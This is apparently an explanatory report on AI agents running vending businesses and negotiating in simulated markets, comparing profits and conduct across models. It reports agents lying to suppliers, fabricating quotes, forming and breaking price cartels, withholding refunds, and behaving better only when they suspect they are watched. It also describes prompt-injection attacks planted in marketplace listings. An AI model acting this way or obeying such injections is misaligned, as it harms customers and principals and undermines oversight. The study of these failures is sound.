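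Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid a supplier over $9,000 for a "membership". It also bargained less effectively with legitimate suppliers, accepting prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

The membership shows how much one decision can affect these averages. A $9,000 loss in one of five runs lowers the average balance by $1,800, and by more if the agent would have used the money to buy stock. The membership probably also accounts for a good part of the thirtyfold difference. The lower prices that Opus 4.7 negotiated are better evidence of a general difference, because an agent buys stock many times a year.

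Anthropic knows what it removed, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ in other ways too. Settling the question would require comparing two copies of the same model, one trained with this component and one without, and Anthropic's account doesn't include that comparison.

Some evidence from outside the simulation supports Anthropic. Opus 4.8 was also somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* also attributes this vulnerability to the removed training. In a post that Backlist collected, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs agreed that weak robustness against adversarial agents was one of the model's failures.

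Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's other tests. On AutomationBench, which gives an agent realistic office workflows in sales, finance and other departments, Opus 4.8 completed 15.5% of the workflows and Opus 4.7 completed 9.9%. A firm that chose its shopkeeper by these scores would have picked the model that was easier to exploit.

Even without the training, Opus 4.8 sometimes behaved badly. Anthropic wrote that Andon Labs had found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour it had seen in other recent models. In its own post, Andon Labs reported no deception or attempts to gain power, but said that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. In one case the model considered whether the collusion could get it reported, decided that the rules didn't forbid it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

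### Too much reasoning

The result surprised Andon Labs enough that it looked for another cause. Claude's effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. When Andon Labs lowered the setting from Max to High, Opus 4.8 did much better, while Opus 4.7 did worse.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7, solo | Opus 4.8, solo |
|---|---|---|
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |

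At Max, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as at High. The extra text filled the context window faster, so the scaffold replaced older material with a summary more than twice as often. Andon Labs hypothesizes that Opus 4.8 thought so much that it kept losing track of its business.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this can explain. Opus 4.7 at Max used about as much reasoning as Opus 4.8 at High, so the two should have lost a similar amount of information to summaries. Comparing them leaves the following gap:

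total gap at Max: $10,937 − $2,992 = $7,945

gap with similar amounts of reasoning: $10,937 − $5,787 = $5,150

share of the gap that remains: 5,150 ÷ 7,945 ≈ 65%

On these numbers, long reasoning explains about a third of the difference between the models, and something else, perhaps the missing training, explains the rest. The estimate is crude because it rests on a handful of runs and because changing the effort setting affects more than the number of summaries. Still, it suggests that neither long reasoning nor the missing training is enough to explain the difference by itself.

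The kinds of mistakes Opus 4.8 made also support this conclusion. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, including biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE. It might well have done this because it forgot which notes it already had. Forgetting is a poorer explanation for its weak bargaining, because a supplier's offer and the reply to it are usually close together in the context window.

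Other mistakes could have either cause. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers almost always choose the cheapest option, it priced a Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price after sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". Neither mistake involved a scammer, so even a model that never fell for fraud could have made them.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between failures and a full context window in the first Vending-Bench. This is weak evidence against the new hypothesis, because most of those agents just lost their oldest messages, and they wrote far less reasoning. A better test would be to give Opus 4.8 a much larger window at Max effort and see whether it still pays for the membership.

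### Fable 5 lies and still does badly

Lies and profits did not come back together in Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested in June 2026. We might have expected them to if the removed training had made Claude both more profitable and less honest. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes the model as a partial step back towards the earlier, less honest models. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

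Yet Fable 5 made much less money than Opus 4.7 at every effort setting. Reducing the amount of reasoning had improved Opus 4.8's results, but Fable 5's were roughly the same at every setting. In the Arena, it finished behind GPT-5.5 and even Opus 4.8, which had seemed too gullible for business.

Fable 5 was the only one of the three to start a price cartel in those five Arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but Andon Labs found that it also proposed coordination more than twice as often per email.

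The model's reasoning about price-fixing was inconsistent. In one run it ruled out the practice as unethical and illegal, even in a simulation, but later considered proposing a price agreement because this could pass as "market stabilization". Claudius had similarly dropped its ban on discount codes after a customer persuaded it, but this agent seems to have persuaded itself.

Fable 5 wouldn't commit insurance fraud, however, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, regardless of how much harm it would do, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

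Anthropic's own tests gave a more favourable picture. Anthropic rated Mythos 5, a model closely related to Fable 5, as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 on alignment. Mythos 5 also got the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. Anthropic expects its resistance to attacks in general to carry over to Fable 5. If the prompt injection result does too, then an agent can be very good at ignoring instructions that strangers plant in its inbox and still be a mediocre trader, because a supplier's bad offer contains no planted instruction.

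### Opus 5 and the broken truces

Claude Opus 5, which Andon Labs tested in July 2026, had the highest solo average of any Claude model at $11,182, which was $245 more than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs gives margins of ±$2,094 and ±$1,181 for the two averages, so the models are practically tied.

Its Arena games against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 attracted more attention. The agents knew their competitors were AI models, but not which ones, because all of them used human names. They could also complain to a management address. Every complaint got a reply saying that management might or might not act on it, but management never did.

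*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how Sol exploited the others in one game. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day. If all three agents keep to the agreement and share the customers equally, each sells 30 bottles at a profit of $0.65 and makes $19.50. If one agent charges a cent less and gets every customer, it makes 90 × $0.64, or $57.60. Joining the agreement is worthwhile only for an agent that expects the others to keep to it or plans to undercut them.

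Opus 5 wrote Sol an angry email but said it wouldn't report Sol, because what Sol had done was competitive and not fraudulent. Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price. Sol promptly complained to the management that Opus 5 had broken the agreement, and asked for it to be fined or disqualified.

Opus 5 wasn't usually the victim. It broke 11 truces across all runs, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These are totals, so they don't account for how many truces each model signed. Breaking a truce also isn't always clearly bad. The agreement on water would have made customers pay more, so they were better off when it collapsed.

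Opus 5's other conduct is harder to excuse. It fabricated competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. It proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, and paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across them.

Breaking agreements can be coherent. An agent that cares only about its final balance should agree to a price floor when this makes its rivals charge more, and undercut them when that earns more. To tell such a plan from inconsistency, one would have to check whether Opus 5 already intended to break the agreements when it made them. The count of 11 and the bank balance don't show this.

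### Honest agents can win

GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that a shopkeeper agent can make money without lying. Playing alone, it averaged $7,524 to Opus 4.7's $10,937, but it earned more than Opus 4.7 when the two competed in the Arena.

It did so while telling suppliers the truth about the prices it had been offered elsewhere. Like Opus 4.7, it received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, but it paid all of them. Its one fault was joining some price cartels in those games, though it turned down every invitation to join one in the later games with Fable 5.

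Nobody has established why GPT-5.5 did so much better against Opus 4.7 than its solo score would suggest. Arena customers nearly always buy from the cheapest machine, so sensible pricing may matter more there than in solo runs, and clever bargaining with suppliers may matter less. The win came from a small number of games, but it shows that an agent can deal honestly, pay full refunds and still beat a dishonest rival.

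The solo leaderboard from September 2026 is also encouraging. GPT-6 Astra came first with $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. The gap between their scores is about the size of Astra's margin of error, so Sol's lies didn't obviously help it, though they may have helped it keep up with a more expensive model.

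| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct in solo and Arena runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, formed a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, paid no refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 (Max), $5,787 (High) | No lies found, joined some cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices, paid refunds, joined some cartels |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, formed cartels, broke truces |
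| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept unpaid goods |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding with rivals about thirty times and rejected the idea each time, but it was willing to lie to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price, a 26% saving.

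In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed to have dealt with this distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at that moment or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This standard probably misses some lies, but it is sensible because without it an agent with a poor memory would seem dishonest.

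These examples also show a weakness in the simulated suppliers. The competing supplier lowered its price because of a claim it couldn't check, just as Claudius used to. A real wholesaler knows the market and might ask to see an invoice. So the simulation may reward lying to suppliers more than a real market would, and the less honest models' balances may be too high.

When Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 competed against one another in four Arena games, Sol won three and averaged $10,530. Opus averaged $8,094 and Grok $7,930. Grok had beaten Opus by about $1,300 when each played alone, but finished slightly behind it in the Arena. With only four games, the reversal may be due to chance.

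### Instructions that reward profit

Under Vending-Bench 2's instructions, only the bank balance counts, and in the games between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 the agents were told to do whatever it took to maximise it. A model could reasonably take this as permission to use ruthless tactics. People who would never cheat a supplier are happy to bluff at poker, because all the players have agreed to a game that allows it.

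GPT-5.5 worked under the same instructions as Opus 4.7 and didn't lie, which weakens this defence. The instructions may bring out dishonesty in a model inclined to it, but they can't be the whole cause. The agent also isn't told that its suppliers and customers have agreed to a game of deception. A shop owner who writes "maximise profit" in an agent's instructions would normally expect it to stay within the law, and would have to face the customers who never got their refunds.

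Still, a real shop would probably give its agent more instructions than a single target. These runs don't show how Opus 5 would behave if told to pay justified refunds. There is some reason to doubt it would comply, since agents in the office shops broke explicit rules against discounts. But they did so to please customers who asked for discounts, and such an agent might find it easier to follow a rule that protects customers.

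### Agents that suspect a test

Many of the models realise that they are in a simulation, which can make their behaviour worse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were only part of the simulation. It was right that they were simulated, and an agent that believes nobody will get hurt may treat real customers better than simulated ones.

Suspicion can also make an agent behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a cartel because it thought the simulation might punish it. Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that refused to collude because it valued ethics more than short-term gains. Both refusals look the same in the results, but an agent that refuses out of fear of punishment might accept the next offer if it thinks nobody is watching. The contrast also assumes that the models' written reasoning gives their real reasons.

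The problem has become worse with newer models. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 spent its simulated year treating everything as a possible test. It recalled the Vending-Bench paper, including how the simulation calculates demand from each product's reference price, base sales and price sensitivity. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, took customers' complaints for exam questions, and doubted whether its trading partners were real.

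Fable 5.2 came only 12th, even though this inside knowledge of how demand works could help an agent set better prices. It placed small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. It isn't clear that its suspicions caused this. An agent that expects every supplier to be a trap might well keep its orders small, but Fable 5 also did poorly, and judging by Andon Labs' account, it was much less preoccupied with being tested.

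A low score no longer has one obvious explanation. Opus 4.8 lost money partly because it trusted suppliers it should have doubted. Fable 5.2 may have lost sales because it was too suspicious of suppliers it should have used. It had reason to be suspicious, since Vending-Bench 2 does include suppliers that cheat or close down and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs lists these features on its website, where any model that can search the internet might find them.

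## Controlled experiments in which agents buy, sell and bargain

A simulated year of vending costs hundreds of dollars in model fees. A single simulated purchase costs far less, so researchers can repeat it thousands of times, changing one thing at a time, such as the model, the price or the order of the listings, to find out what causes the agent's choices to change.

Suppose an agent pays $15 for a can opener when it could have bought an equally good one for $10. The seller may have lied about the cheaper one, the agent may have known all the facts but haggled badly, or it may have chosen the more expensive one only because it was listed first. The principal loses $5 in all three cases, but only the third makes the agent inconsistent. An agent that believed a lie can still have coherent preferences, and so can one that wanted the lower price but failed to get it. But if swapping the two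 listings reverses the agent's choice while the facts stay the same, no single ranking of the can openers fits both choices.

### Lies and double bookings

Wang, Shi and colleagues (*BazaarBench*, 2026) simulated a second-hand market like eBay, where 100 agents trade with one another. After 30 simulated days, they made copies of the market. In each copy, a model under test took over the same 20 agents for another week, while the other 80 carried on as before. They tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in three markets and under three sets of instructions.

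The ordinary instructions told agents to describe goods truthfully and list only what they owned. Even so, in 15% of the deals that the tested agents made as sellers, the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. All five models tried to sell the same item to several buyers. In one case, GPT-5.5 promised its only tablet to two people. The platform doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so the agent has to keep track of its own promises. Each conversation can look reasonable by itself even when the promises conflict. A shopkeeper agent that deals with each customer in a separate conversation runs the same risk.

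These sellers probably weren't trying to cheat anyone, but deadlines made the problem worse. When the researchers told agents to complete three sales within five days and two purchases within three days, attempts to sell the same item twice rose from 71 to 107.

The third set of instructions told the agents to get money out of others, for example by listing things they didn't own. The share of bad sales rose to 33%, but the increase varied widely between models. GPT-5.4's share rose from 14% to 55%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13% to 16%. Agents' average earnings for the week rose from $20 to $33, mostly from sales of items they had never had.

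This gain depended on buyers accepting whatever they got. Wang and colleagues recalculated the earnings assuming that buyers who inspected an item would notice the problem and refuse it. The agents with dishonest instructions then earned $18.18, compared with $17.65 for those with ordinary instructions. A basic check of the goods would have removed nearly all the profit from lying, without any change in what the buyers wanted.

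In the three original markets, agents made 282 visible claims about reputation that the platform's records didn't support, but no other agent acted on any of them.

### False claims in a market for dinner

Older models were sometimes easier to impress. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation from Microsoft, had agents look for restaurants or contractors on behalf of customers, while other agents represented the businesses. A sale works like this:

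1. The customer's agent searches and gets a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. It sends messages to some of them, for example to ask about prices or whether there is outdoor seating.
3. A business's agent answers, and can send an order proposal that lists items and prices.
4. The customer's agent pays for one of the proposals, which completes the sale.

The researchers measured how well each customer did with a formula:

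customer's gain = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of what the customer wants. The fit is 1 if the order includes every item and the business has every amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music, so the value is $22. If the agent pays $10 at a suitable restaurant, the customer gains $12. If it pays $9 at a restaurant without music, the fit is 0 and the customer loses $9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers.

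When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare, but they did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. Lengthening the list of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced welfare, by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers then let a business put false claims in its description. It claimed awards it hadn't won, invented 50,000 satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at its competitors. In two further versions, it used prompt injection. In one it instructed the customer's agent to choose this business, and in the other it made up an emergency that ruled out the competitors.

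These manipulations barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although Gemini made extra payments to the dishonest restaurant in response to the fake emergency. GPT-4o and two small open models did badly, and often sent all their payments to the manipulator when it used prompt injection. Fake credentials and invented popularity also worked on the two small models.

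These are failures of judgement about whom to believe, and the agents may still have had sensible preferences about restaurants.

### Knowing more and getting less

An agent can be lied to in a negotiation and still do well. In one recent experiment, the agents that were lied to got the better deals. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggle with copies of themselves over groceries such as rice and canned tuna. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer had a higher maximum, so a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and wrote a message. Once the buyer offered at least as much as the seller asked, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

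In some trials, one agent knew both its own limit and the other's. Game theory predicts that this agent will get most of the gain, but it got less than half with each of the five models.

Suppose the seller won't go below $1.50 and the buyer won't go above $2.50. Going by Opus 4.7's average results, a seller that knows the buyer's limit would sell for about $1.79. If only the buyer knows both limits, the price would be about $2.14, so the seller would earn 35 cents more despite not knowing the buyer's limit.

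The informed agents tried to mislead their counterparties. Another model rated their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful). Opus 4.7 averaged about 1, the score for statements that are misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting but still did better than the informed ones. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents conceded to ambitious offers from uninformed agents that lacked the information to judge how much they could reasonably ask for.

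Counting only the lies would therefore misidentify the losers. The informed seller bargains badly, but its preferences may still be consistent. It prefers $2.14 to $1.79, and accepts $1.79 because it prefers that to no sale.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, and compared it with an untrained copy. Anthropic's account of how Claude Opus 4.8 lost the business training of Opus 4.7 lacks this comparison. The trained agents got better prices and became less honest, although nobody had rewarded them for deception. This supports Anthropic's explanation, at least for a much smaller model.

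But training for profit didn't make the model harder to fool. When neither side knew the other's limit, a trained buyer was slightly more credulous than an untrained one, and this happened again in about ten separate training runs. So models may need separate training to resist scams.

In one version, the trained seller got the untrained buyer to pay more on average than the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to walk away. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had already found agents breaking such limits while haggling over real consumer products, with buyers going over budget and sellers selling below cost. Breaking a limit is worse than striking a poor bargain, because the agent is ignoring something its principal has told it. But it doesn't show circular preferences, since the agent may have lost track of the limit or put more weight on closing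 a deal.

Agents also seem reluctant to use a strong position. In theory, a negotiator that loses little by waiting can hold out for most of the gain from a deal. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers that lost more than sellers by waiting got about 40% of the gain, although theory predicts closer to 10%. Buyers that lost less than sellers got 71%, instead of nearly 90%. A firm in a weak position might do rather well against such an agent. It might also do better selling to the agent than buying from it, since nearly all of the 13 models in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) kept more of the gain from each deal as sellers than as buyers, though they closed slightly fewer deals as sellers.

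### Project Deal

Most of these experiments pit a model against itself. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) instead tested what happens when one side has a stronger model, using people's actual belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office each told Claude, in an interview of under ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in Slack for a week, and nobody could intervene.

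Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and employees brought in and exchanged the goods their agents had traded in it, including snowboards and ping-pong balls. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

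The people didn't know which model they had. The models were assigned at random, and the same people offered the same things in all four markets, so differences in the results can't come from Opus users owning nicer things.

| Measure | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Completed deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower |

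The median price was $12, so these differences are more than 20% of a typical item's price. In one case, a seller offered the same broken folding bike to the same buyer in two markets. Haiku sold it for $38 and Opus for $65.

Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but the two groups bought different items. When Anthropic compared prices for the same item, having a Haiku buyer added only $2.45. The rest of the $5.55 gap probably reflects the difference in what the groups bought.

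People with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. After the trading, Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

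A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike is pleased to be rid of it, and in a normal market would never learn about the $65. Being represented by a weaker negotiator leaves only a series of slightly worse prices, without the kind of evidence that exploitation by a customer often leaves, such as a forged document or a free PlayStation.

Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, which explains nearly all the difference.

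This finding is weaker than the one about models. Nobody assigned the instructions at random, so people who wanted a tough negotiator may have differed in other ways, as their asking prices suggest. The estimates are also imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, but the plausible range, calculated from Anthropic's p-value, includes a saving of about $3, which would be worth more than having Opus.

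Other research suggests that instructions do matter. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro et al. ran a large competition between negotiating agents and had GPT-4.5 score how much each entrant's prompt emphasised warmth and dominance. Warmth was crucial to an agent's success. Dominance helped an agent get more out of the deals it made, but had no significant effect on other outcomes. Competition entrants probably put more work into their prompts than colleagues did in a ten-minute interview, so both results may be right.

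### The same products in a different place

A product's position on a page affects whether an agent buys it, and the positions that make a purchase more likely differ between models. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues found this with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* A longer account of the experiment, published under the same title by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), covers older models.

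The researchers built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products at random, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "Sponsored". They did this 500 times for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and each time asked an agent to buy one item.

All three older models preferred the top row. Within a row, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If all eight products were identical, Claude would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and would be about five times as likely to choose it if it were moved to the middle of the top row.

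A preference for the top row would be harmless if it only decided between identical products, but these agents were willing to pay more for products there. Allouah and colleagues calculated how much a seller could raise a product's price without losing sales after moving it from the bottom row to the top. The price could roughly double when the buyer was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and rise by 17% when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

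This is the clearest evidence of inconsistent choice in these experiments. Random variation between calls can't explain it, because that would scatter the purchases rather than tie them to a product's position on the page. The products were shuffled at random, so being in the top row was no sign of quality. The agents weren't told about the shuffling and could reasonably have assumed that it was, because real shops often put good or popular products first. But telling them to ignore position barely reduced the effect, and it remained when they got a plain text list instead of a web page.

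An "Overall Pick" badge, which looks like the shop's own recommendation, raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly. Both labels could give an agent information about the product, so a perfectly coherent shopper might respond to them.

In another test, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. No sensible set of preferences favors paying more for the same product. However, the models made fewer such mistakes when the price difference was larger, which suggests that they sometimes overlooked the price rather than preferring to pay more.

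Sellers can take advantage of these habits without lying. The researchers asked an AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. In three quarters of cases this made no clear difference. In the rest the effect could be large, and one phone cover gained almost 24 percentage points of market share when Gemini was the shopper.

Agents' position preferences also vary between models and between versions of the same model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that 13 of 17 models were sensitive to the order in which they viewed two products with matched prices and ratings, and most of those preferred the second one. A seller who wants to exploit these preferences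 therefore needs to know which model the shopping agent uses.

Human shoppers are also inconsistent in this way, and a listing's position sometimes sways them more than it sways AI agents. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models with field data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more listings than people did and were less deterred by a low rank, but unlike people, they were least likely to look at listings in the middle. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also reports less position bias in most models than in humans.

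### What a sentence is worth

Choice rates can make a weak influence look strong. If two pairs of headphones are identical, a trivial remark about one of them may decide the choice every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore measured influence in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They listed each product first equally often so that position couldn't distort the result.

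The main results are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, choosing between headphones:

| Difference between the two descriptions | Does it add information? | Extra price that cancels its effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock" | A little | 1.6% |
| A best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers | Yes | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | Yes | 19.8% |
| A percentage instead of the same fraction | No | 0% |
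| The same rating on another scale | No | 0% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it, instead of 1 in 10 return it | No | 22.3% |

When prices were equal, agents chose the product with the sentence about low stock 95% of the time, but they would pay almost nothing extra for it. A best-seller claim was worth about $17 to them on a $130 pair of headphones. That may be too much, but it isn't inconsistent to pay more for something that thousands of other people have bought.

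The last row shows inconsistent behavior. GPT-4o would pay up to $29 more for the $130 headphones when told that nine in ten buyers keep them than when told that one in ten returns them, though both descriptions state the same fact.

In principle, a trader could use this to build a money pump. The agent has headphones with the gloomy description and pays $20 to swap them for an identical pair with the cheerful one. The trader then switches the two descriptions and makes the same offer again. Buecheler and colleagues didn't try this, and an agent with a record of the first trade might well refuse the second.

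The effect varies greatly between models. The wording about returns offset a 7.6% higher price for Claude Sonnet, but had no effect on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 or on Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. Amazon's small Nova Micro kept choosing the cheerful description at more than twice the price, but it hardly reacted to prices at all, so the figure is weak evidence of the sentence's own effect.

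The same method can put a price on being listed first. For price-sensitive models, the first position was worth at most 3.2%, far less than the doubling that Allouah and colleagues found for the top row. The two studies used different models and tasks. When two products are side by side, the cheaper one is easy to spot, but an agent looking at a page of eight has more reason to stop early.

### Taking the first offer

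Accepting an offer too early was the most common failing in Magentic Marketplace. When three businesses sent proposals, the customer's agent usually accepted the first to arrive. It chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but it was only 4.5-fold in the mildest case, in which GPT-4.1 hired contractors and chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

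Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every false claim, accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions. An agent can therefore be hard to deceive and still choose based on something irrelevant. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for businesses near the top of the search results, so their bias toward early options was specific to the order in which offers arrived.

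These agents had instructions to find the lowest price among suitable businesses, and an agent that never looks at the second offer can't know whether it is cheaper. Accepting the first good offer can be sensible when waiting is a drawback. A person who needs a plumber today may hire the first one who calls back, and that fits a consistent ranking. But the formula for welfare doesn't penalise waiting.

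This habit may also explain why longer lists of search results made agents do worse. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an agent with more results contacts more unsuitable businesses, so an unsuitable one is more likely to answer first.

The order of replies could be more dangerous to an AI shopkeeper than the layout of a page, because any supplier can arrange to answer quickly, whereas the website's operator decides what goes in the top row. A scammer with an automatic reply would beat an honest wholesaler whose staff check the warehouse before quoting.

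### Cheap goods and short trades

These experiments are limited by being small and simplified. The restaurants in Magentic Marketplace are fictional, and a meal without live music counts as worthless, though a real customer would probably still value it. Buecheler and colleagues used only six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. Their 12.9% figure for the best-seller claim is an average over pairs that ranged from 10% to more than 26%, and rewording the request to the model changed the strongest effects by up to 8 percentage points. The ranking of the sentences is more reliable than the exact percentages.

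Findings from simulated markets can be fragile. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) describes a market in which the large apparent benefit of protective rules to customers depended largely on the scaffold. Giving the sellers stronger incentives also didn't steadily raise their profits, so it was doubtful whether they were behaving like sellers.

Project Deal avoided some of these problems because people wanted the goods. This also exposed a kind of failure that invented goods would have hidden. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which a simulation with a list of desired items would have counted as a perfect match.

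But Project Deal was a friendly market among colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic didn't try to make it adversarial. The grocery bargaining experiments end after six rounds, and the agents remember nothing between negotiations. BazaarBench runs for weeks, but its agents trade with other agents, which have no reason to spend hours on a prank. In the newsroom test, the agents first refused the forged board minutes and accepted them only after a long discussion, so an experiment that ended at the first purchase would have counted the refusal as a success.

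## Whether the recorded losses show incoherence

One loss in Andon Labs' 2025 safety report looks very much like textbook arbitrage. An agent in an office shop sold a customer $50,000 of store credit and then let him pay for it with that same credit.

### Fifty dollars of credit for a dollar

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. During its "happy hour," nearly everything cost $1, including expensive special orders, and the agent also agreed to sell a car for $1. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark saw nothing in stock that he wanted, so he asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

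A second customer, Ben, offered to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first took him to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, and was delighted. Ben asked it to do the maths correctly. It multiplied $50 by 1,000, got $50,000, and was delighted again. Moments later it let Ben use his new credit to pay the $1,000, and took off another $13 for things he had ordered:

$50,000 − $1,000 − $13 = $48,987

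So Ben had $48,987 left to spend and had paid nothing. Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000, which leaves out the $13.

The agent had two prices for the same thing. When it sold credit, a dollar of credit cost two cents. When it accepted credit as payment, a dollar of credit counted as a full dollar. A customer who kept using credit to buy more credit would have multiplied it by fifty each time:

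| Round | Customer pays | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 in cash | $50 in credit |
| 2 | $50 in credit | $2,500 in credit |
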